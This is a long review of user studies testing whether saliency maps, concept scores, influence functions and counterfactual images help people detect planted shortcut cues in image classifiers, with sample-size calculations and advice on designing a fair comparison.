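About half of the 200 participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals.

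The study tested TCAV and influence functions as well as SmoothGrad heatmaps. TCAV scores how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
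|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who didn't know about the possible cues did not conclusively reject the shortcut model with any of the explanations. Among those who knew, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV gives a score for a named concept, which may be easier to act on than a bright patch in a heatmap. But TCAV can't reveal a cue that nobody suspects, because someone has to think of the concept first.

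The explanations were of some use to the uninformed participants. Their median rating for the shortcut model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three. With influence functions, their median for the normal model was also 3, so that explanation may only have made them more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4, which suggests that some participants noticed a problem. But these medians are coarse. Participants who had been warned but saw no explanation rated the shortcut model above the normal one.

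A participant's willingness to deploy a model also doesn't show whether they found its shortcut. They might reject the model because its heatmaps look messy, or notice the shortcut and recommend the model anyway because its predictions are right. Adebayo and colleagues asked for a reason with each rating but analyzed only the ratings, so the study doesn't show how many people identified the shortcut.

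### Huskies and wolves

The best evidence that heatmaps can help comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021). They trained a classifier on biased photographs so that it told huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues had used a similar classifier in 2016 to show that people trusted it less after seeing explanations. Colin and colleagues wanted to measure understanding instead of trust, so they asked people to predict the classifier's answers.

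The analysis covers 242 people recruited online, with about 30 in each of eight groups. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so someone who simply recognized the animals would do no better than chance.

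One group saw no heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps of what stands out visually in the photograph, computed without the classifier, to check whether any colorful overlay would make people pay more attention. The usefulness of a method is its group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps:

Utility = accuracy with heatmaps / accuracy without heatmaps

| Heatmap | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Utility |
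|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 1 |
| Control, not based on the classifier | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 1.06 |
| Gradient × input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 1.34 |

People predicted the classifier's answers significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no heatmap. In the last round, they predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly with Grad-CAM, compared with 62.9% without heatmaps. People who saw Grad-CAM probably understood that the background mattered, since it would be hard to reach that accuracy from the animals alone.

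This test was easier than a real audit. It had one dominant cue, and the heatmaps highlighted the background when people would expect them to highlight the animal. The experimenters also supplied many photographs that the classifier got wrong because of the cue. A husky misclassified as a wolf is a strong hint even without a heatmap, but such images are rare in data with a planted shortcut. Colin and colleagues tested only the biased classifier, so the study doesn't show how often heatmaps would lead people to suspect the background when the classifier ignores it.

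### A program in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations can't reveal an unknown cue. They point out a weakness in the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a toy example, K-SSD barely distinguished useless heatmaps from ideal ones, with pure noise scoring 0.965 and perfect heatmaps scoring 1.000.

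Their alternative replaces the user with a program. The models they tested classify simple computer-drawn shapes, and the planted cue is a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. The procedure for each cue is:

1. Train 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models, each with different starting weights.
2. Make heatmaps with 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a separate network to tell from a heatmap which kind of model it came from.
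4. Test that network on heatmaps from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the network's accuracy in step 4, so 0.5 is chance level. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients heatmaps on two sets of shapes. The "unrelated images" don't contain the cue and belong to classes that never appeared with it in training.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
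|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

On 3dshapes, the network could almost always tell a shortcut model from a normal one, even from heatmaps of unrelated images. Cardozo and colleagues note that those heatmaps contain no obvious sign that a person could use. Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut without helping people see it, which fits the poor results of the uninformed participants in the dog-breed study.

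The network was also trained and tested on the same cue. It learned from heatmaps of 140 models labeled with the correct answers, a collection that someone auditing a single classifier would not have. A harder test would be to train the network on heatmaps for the square and the stripe, then check whether it also recognizes models that rely on noise.

### When the location isn't enough

A heatmap can easily highlight the background of a husky photograph. Colin and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped. They suspect this is because heatmaps don't show which features the classifier uses in the highlighted regions. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), a doctoral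 thesis that draws on this work, Fel concludes that heatmaps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

Heatmaps may direct attention away from some shortcuts. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the network's results on 12 similar examples, and half the participants also saw heatmaps of those examples. People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a small but statistically significant difference. Neither group was more confident.

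Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and people mentioned background and color more often. The network had no planted shortcut, so we can't tell which group was more accurate. But if it had relied on overall brightness or tint, people who saw heatmaps would probably have named the wrong features. Alqaraawi and colleagues also raise this concern.

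### When nobody suspects the cue

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can choose X-rays that have one and generate a heatmap for the class that the tag accompanies. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this method for confirming a visible cue. An auditor who has no such suspicion may look at the wrong images.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example with a red patch planted in sheep and cow photographs. The network misclassified a sheep that had no patch as a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the patch, because it wasn't in the photograph. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training image and highlighting the important pixels there revealed the patch. An auditor would still have to recognize it as a shortcut.

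A heatmap can highlight the place where a missing cue would have been. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a marker planted in one class. On images with the marker, the brightest point of the heatmap fell on it 96% of the time with a plain saliency map and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM. On images without the marker, the brightest point fell where the marker usually appeared 56% of the time with the plain saliency map and 92% of the time with Grad-CAM. An auditor who kept seeing an empty patch highlighted might become suspicious, but couldn't tell from the heatmap what was missing.

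### Describing a fault and acting on it

What participants are asked also matters, because people can describe what is wrong with a classifier and still make poor decisions about it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning to compare two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labeled as buses and trains, so it was really a car detector. This is a labeling fault rather than a planted shortcut, but it also makes a classifier respond to the wrong thing.

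After seeing 32 examples, participants judged which classifier was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. Some saw heatmaps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the new images. A third kind of heatmap, the "oracle", followed simple rules that revealed the better classifier.

| Heatmap | Correct choices, heatmaps with examples only | Correct choices, heatmaps with new images too |
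|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without heatmaps chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Accuracy with heatmaps did not differ significantly from this after correction for multiple comparisons, even for the oracle. The drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad came closest to significance. With only about six people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

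Going by the reported percentages, 5 of the 12 people who saw oracle heatmaps mentioned in their written descriptions that one classifier mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw real heatmaps and 1 of the 6 who saw none. These groups are very small, but a clear enough heatmap may help people notice a fault without improving their choices. Im and colleagues suggest that some participants knew about the mistakes with cars but didn't see them as the main difference between the classifiers.

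Jabbour and colleagues found a similar gap in a much larger study of clinicians. They asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, Healthcare Dive reports. Image-based explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

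These clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, not to find out what the model relied on. Some may have noticed the highlighted bones without concluding that they should ignore the prediction. An auditor looking for faults might do better with the same heatmaps, so the result is stronger evidence about heatmaps as a safeguard in everyday use than as an audit tool.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

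Recent user studies have mostly compared heatmaps with one another or measured what people think of them. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 people used heatmaps to estimate how accurate an ImageNet classifier was on a given class. With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for Guided Backprop and 21 for LIME, which highlights whole segments of the image. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Because everyone saw heatmaps, the study doesn't show whether people estimate accuracy better with them than without them.

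Guided Backprop scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures that Kares and colleagues computed, yet people did better with Grad-CAM. Colin and colleagues also found that common measures of how faithfully a heatmap reflects the model didn't predict how much it helped people. So Guided Backprop's high K-SSD for the hospital tag is not a good reason to expect people to find the tag more easily with it.

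Other recent studies ask questions that are further from an audit:

- *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the classification.
- *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object in a photograph a heatmap was focusing on.
- *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told people about shortcut learning, with the example of wolves and snow, and asked them to mark suspicious concepts in models built to be interpretable.

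None of these studies measures how often people discover a planted cue in an ordinary classifier when they haven't been warned. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes closer, although it uses time series instead of images. Participants saw heatmaps that highlighted the true pattern to varying degrees, predicted the AI's classifications, and then described in their own words what pattern they thought it used. The same questions would suit a test on images that includes both a model with a planted shortcut and a normal model.

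## Do people find it more often from counterfactual images?

The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to see either diffusion counterfactuals or saliency maps for the same shortcut model, then ask them to name the cue. There seems to be no such study on arXiv, where most papers in this field appear.

Five user studies come closest to answering this question. Sixt and colleagues, and Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *OCTET*, tested whether people could find planted cues, but neither team made its counterfactuals with a diffusion model. The other three studies used diffusion images but didn't ask anyone to find a planted cue. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) tested their method DiffEx in *Explaining in Diffusion*, and Carnemolla and colleagues tested the text reports that DEXTER generates about a classifier. The fifth study tested DIFFusion, a method for teaching people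 to tell similar things apart.

| Study | What people saw | Comparison | Planted cue | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | Counterfactuals from an invertible network | Predictions only; concepts | An animal's color and shape | Mark five listed attributes as relevant or irrelevant |
| Zemni and colleagues | Counterfactuals from a GAN | Predictions only | Cars on the left | Predict decisions, then describe the classifier in their own words |
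| Kazimi and colleagues | Diffusion edits with a label | Grad-CAM; GAN edits | None | Pick the edited attribute from four options |
| DIFFusion | Diffusion edits | Unedited images; another method's edits | None | Classify new images |
| Carnemolla and colleagues | Text reports based on diffusion images | Reports on a balanced classifier | Gender | Rate reports, knowing which classifier had the bias |

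Only the DiffEx study compared edited images with saliency maps.

### Peeky and Stretchy

In the Two4Two study, Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes the network used to tell Peeky from Stretchy: the legs, the planted color and shape cues, or something else. They published their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting data.

Their counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can turn an image into a list of features and turn the features back into the image:

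z = φ(x), f(x) = wᵀz + b

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Here φ turns the image x into features z, and the classifier's score f(x) is a weighted sum of those features. Adding a multiple α of the weights w to the features changes the score by α·wᵀw, and running the network backward then produces the edited image x̃. The same network both classifies the image and produces the edit, whereas a diffusion counterfactual needs a separate generator.

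Every participant saw a grid of 50 images, in ten rows of five. In the counterfactual group, each row showed one animal edited to look progressively less like a Peeky and more like a Stretchy to the network. The predictions-only group saw unedited images of different animals, sorted into columns by the network's score. In the third group, each row showed five images with highlighted regions corresponding to one "concept", a pattern an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity.

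The participants had academic degrees and were recruited online. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network, giving a written reason. Someone who guessed would get half the answers right.

The researchers first checked that the task was hard enough in a study of 50 people, analyzing data from 43. When shown only predictions, 86% recognized that the legs were relevant, but only 49% recognized that color was. For the main study, the researchers recruited 240 people, 80 per group, and analyzed data from 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

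| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Predictions only (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Animal color | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Overall | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

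People's overall performance with counterfactuals and with predictions only differed by less than four percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.441). The researchers had predicted that people would do better with counterfactuals.

Counterfactuals did help people find color, the harder of the two planted cues. The differences for color (P = 0.033) and leg position (P < 0.001) were both significant after correction for multiple tests. But the plan published in advance didn't include tests of single attributes, so these results are more tentative than the overall comparison.

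Exclusions may also have widened the gap for color. After reading the written answers, Sixt and colleagues excluded participants who had copied and pasted text or badly misunderstood the task, 18 from the counterfactual group but only 9 from the predictions-only group. If all of them had been kept and had answered the color question wrong, the counterfactual group would have scored 64% instead of 82%, and the predictions-only group 53% instead of 59%. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

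The answer key counts block shape as relevant, although the network hardly uses it. Scoring shape as irrelevant would lower both groups' averages by about 16 or 17 points, so the comparison would barely change.

### A faint change in the background

People who saw counterfactuals did worse on the background, which was not useful for the network's classification. To find out why, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure each attribute in the edited images. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position changed by an average of 0.66 along a row of images, shape by 0.62, color by 0.44 and the background by 0.045.

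In their written answers, 29 people said they saw no change in the background and 21 said they saw one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 decided the change was too slight to be important. Only 13 of the 62 people answered the background question wrongly, so the faint change probably explains nearly all the mistakes.

Diffusion counterfactuals could cause the same kind of false alarm. ACE, FastDiME and SCE restore regions that have barely changed, which might prevent it, but there seems to be no test of this with people. A larger change introduced by the generator would remain after that step, and people would find it harder to dismiss.

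The written answers also suggest why color was difficult to find from predictions alone. Some participants expected a relevant cue to fit every image, so when they saw blue animals in both classes, they concluded that color didn't matter. Most of them failed to find the color cue. Others did better by thinking about what was more likely. Most planted shortcuts also have exceptions, so an auditor who looks only at predictions could make the same mistake. A counterfactual avoids some of this confusion by showing the same animal in different colors.

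The concepts group did worse than guessing. About 81% of its members thought the background was relevant, and 68% thought color wasn't. Some complained that the highlighted region covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether color, shape or rotation mattered. Saliency maps have the same problem when cues overlap. But this result doesn't show how a saliency group would have done, because the concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's score and a heatmap of the decision itself might have helped more.

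### Cars on the left

Zemni and colleagues asked people to describe a classifier's behavior in their own words, which is closer to a real audit than marking attributes on a list. The classifier predicts from an image of a driving scene whether the car can turn right. They trained it with a deliberate flaw, so that cars on the left side of the road also influenced the prediction.

OCTET makes counterfactuals with a GAN that represents a street scene as 40 "blobs", each with a position, a size and an appearance. Many blobs correspond to objects such as cars. OCTET adjusts the blobs until the classifier's decision flips, so a counterfactual can move a car or switch on its brake lights.

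The researchers randomly split 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning into two groups of 20. Both groups studied 16 scenes with the classifier's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual for each scene. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new scenes without counterfactuals. Finally, participants explained one of their answers and wrote down whether they had noticed any problem or any particular or unexpected behavior in the classifier.

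| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 70% | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Predictions only | 52.5% | 0% (0 of 20) |

This is the best evidence so far that counterfactual images can reveal a cue people haven't been told about. The difference in predictions was statistically significant (p = 0.0028), and the difference in how many people mentioned the left side is far too large to be chance. But the group had only 20 people, so the true rate of discovery with counterfactuals could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%.

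The conditions were also favorable for finding the shortcut. The classifier was wrong on half of the scenes, as in the husky and wolf study whose protocol the researchers adapted. The final questions hinted that there might be a problem, although this didn't help anyone in the predictions-only group.

Zemni and colleagues scored the written answers by counting how many people used the word "left". This count doesn't measure how many people gave wrong explanations. Several people in the predictions-only group wrote about yellow or white road markings, which may or may not have affected the classifier. Someone who wrongly blamed the markings would be counted the same as someone who noticed nothing. The study also didn't include a normal model for comparison, so we don't know how often OCTET's edits would lead people to suspect cars on the left when the classifier ignores them.

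False alarms are possible because rebuilding a photograph from blobs changes some details before the search for a counterfactual begins. Zemni and colleagues identify this reconstruction as the main source of unnecessary changes in their edits.

Seven of the 20 people missed the flaw despite seeing counterfactuals. The researchers conclude that people can miss a cue that is present in the edits, and they criticize tests that use only a neural network as the judge. The same objection applies to the dominant rate in the SCE benchmark.

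These results don't show whether counterfactual images are more useful than saliency maps, or equally useful, because the classifiers, cues and participants differed from those in the husky and wolf study of Grad-CAM. Dividing 70% by 52.5% gives a utility of 1.33, almost the same as the 1.34 for Grad-CAM in that study.

### Picking the edited part of a bird

The DiffEx study compared diffusion edits with Grad-CAM but addressed a different question. DiffEx has a language model list visual attributes, such as beak shape or throat color. DiffEx then uses a text-guided diffusion model to change each attribute in photographs, and ranks the attributes by how the classifier responds. It can only reveal cues on the list.

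Kazimi and colleagues showed 35 people sets of three bird pictures: the original, an edited version and an explanation. Participants chose which of four attributes the explanation highlighted, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. An answer was correct if it named the attribute the experimenters had edited. On average, people answered correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx (an older method that edits images with a GAN) and 53% with Grad-CAM.

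DiffEx had a large advantage because its explanation included the name of the attribute. People could have chosen the right answer by reading the label without noticing the edit. StylEx came without labels, so comparing it with Grad-CAM is a fairer test of edits against heatmaps, though not of diffusion edits.

The answer key also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because it was based on the attribute an experimenter had changed, while Grad-CAM shows which regions matter to the classifier. In one example, the edit changed the beak, and the heatmap highlighted both the beak and the wing. If the classifier used the wing, the heatmap was accurate, even though highlighting the wing made the answer in the key harder to find.

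The results varied by attribute. Grad-CAM did worst on feather texture (35%) and the presence of a crest (36%), and best on upper-body color (76%), where it beat StylEx (65%). The same people seem to have judged all three methods, so seeing an edit with one method may have helped them recognize it with another.

The classifier had no planted shortcut, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that people can find one. In a separate study, Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how well DiffEx's edits changed only the intended attribute. The average rating was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces, which suggests that people often noticed other changes. An auditor could take any of those changes for a cue the classifier uses.

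### Learning from diffusion images

The study of DIFFusion shows that people can learn a subtle visual difference from diffusion edits. The method starts from a numerical summary c of an image and shifts it toward the other class:

ĉ = c + ω·Δc

Δc is the difference between the average summaries of the two classes, and ω sets the strength of the edit. A diffusion model generates an image that matches ĉ while keeping most of the original's structure. No classifier determines the direction of the edit, so the result shows how two sets of images differ rather than what a particular classifier uses.

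The study had three groups of ten people. One group studied ordinary images of both classes, one watched videos in which images gradually turned into DIFFusion's edits, and one watched similar videos made with the best competing method. After three minutes of study, everyone classified 50 new images. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Study material | Two kinds of simulated black hole | Monarch and viceroy butterflies |
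|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6 | 61.6 |
| Competing method's edits | 77.2 | 62.8 |
| DIFFusion's edits | 90.8 | 87.8 |

DIFFusion's edits clearly helped, while the competing method's edits made almost no difference. So the quality of the edits matters a great deal, and a good result for one diffusion method may not hold for another.

These participants knew there was a difference to learn, and nobody asked them whether it was a valid way to tell the classes apart. When DIFFusion edited photographs of two kinds of grass, one from dry regions and one from humid regions, it changed the background more than the plants. A person could learn to separate such photographs by their backgrounds and score well on more images from the same collection. An auditor has to notice the background difference and also recognize that the classifier shouldn't rely on it.

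### When people already know the answer

Carnemolla and colleagues planted gender as a cue for age. They trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on photographs with more men in one age group and more women in the other, and the second on photographs with equal numbers of men and women. For each age group, DEXTER generated 50 images that the classifier being tested confidently put in that group. A language model then captioned the images and wrote a report on possible biases.

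The researchers paid 100 online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how accurately the reports described the presence or absence of gender bias. The average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 for the two reports on the biased classifier, and 3.89 and 3.88 for those on the balanced one. Each question stated whether the classifier had been trained with a gender bias, so these high ratings don't show whether the workers would have discovered the bias themselves. The workers also judged written reports, while an edited image comes without a written explanation.

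The workers also described what DEXTER's images had in common with the regions highlighted in heatmaps. In *Diffexplainer* (2024), 100 graduate students did a similar task, rating how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real ones. Both studies judged the images against the highlighted regions, so they can't show which kind of explanation is more informative.

Other studies test only whether edits look real. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), ophthalmologists and AI experts tried to pick out the counterfactual from sets of three eye images. A counterfactual that an eye doctor can't pick out is realistic, but the doctor might still be unable to say what had changed or why the change affected the classifier's output.

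### How many people a comparison needs

Most of these studies were too small to detect a moderate difference between two explanations. Suppose that 60% of people can name a cue from saliency maps and 80% can name it from counterfactuals. The experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

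n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.8:

n = 7.84 · (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 78.4

The study therefore needs about 80 people per group, or 160 in all. With 20 per group, as in the OCTET study, it would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. The OCTET result was significant because its gap was much larger, at 65 percentage points. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 60% against 70%, would take about 350 people per group.

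The two relevant groups in the Two4Two study had 62 and 71 people. That would give the study about a 74% chance of detecting a difference of 60% versus 80% on one attribute, and less after correction for multiple tests.

### Why a fair test needs more than two groups

Comparing counterfactuals and saliency maps on only one shortcut model would show which group of people named the cue more often, but not which explanation was more trustworthy. In an example with invented numbers, separate groups audit a shortcut model that uses a hospital tag and a normal model that ignores it. The table shows how many people say the model relies on the tag.

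| Explanation | Shortcut model | Normal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Saliency maps | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Predictions only | 55% | 5% | 50 points |

Counterfactuals appear to work best on the shortcut model, but half the people who see them also say the model uses the tag when it doesn't. Their answers therefore distinguish the two models less well than the saliency group's answers do.

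Comparison with the predictions-only group shows that the heatmaps didn't help either. They raised the share of people who named the tag by five points for both models, so people became slightly more suspicious but no better at telling the models apart. In the Two4Two study, people reached 84.5% with counterfactuals, which would have looked like a clear success if Sixt and colleagues hadn't found that people reached 80.8% with predictions alone.

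Including the normal model also increases the number of people needed. To test whether the 30-point and 50-point differences really differ, the experimenters have to add up the uncertainty from four groups:

n = 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.09) / 0.04 ≈ 145

With 145 people in each of six groups, the study would need 870 participants, which is large for this field but not especially expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one explanation with their predictions-only condition would cost about £1,400. If that estimate covers two groups of 80 people, the larger study would cost roughly £7,600 at the same rate.

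### What to ask and what to show

Researchers should ask participants which cue the model relies on, not whether it is fit for use, because Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Participants could first describe in their own words what the model relies on, then mark a list of possible cues. This order would separate the cues they discovered themselves from those they recognized only after a hint. People who don't know which explanation a participant saw should score the written answers, including any wrong cues.

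The experimenters could warn only some participants about a possible shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Saliency maps might work well for people who already suspect a tag, while counterfactuals might have a larger advantage among those who don't.

Both groups should see the same photographs for the same length of time, and neither should see the names of the attributes. The experimenters should choose the counterfactuals at random from all successful flips, including adversarial edits, because an auditor would have to look through those too. Reporting results for everyone assigned to a group, as well as for those left after exclusions, would show whether one explanation had confused more people.

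Using only one planted cue could determine the result, because a tag in the corner suits saliency maps, while color on an object suits counterfactuals. The test should include both cues, with several networks trained on each, so that the result doesn't depend on one cue or one network.
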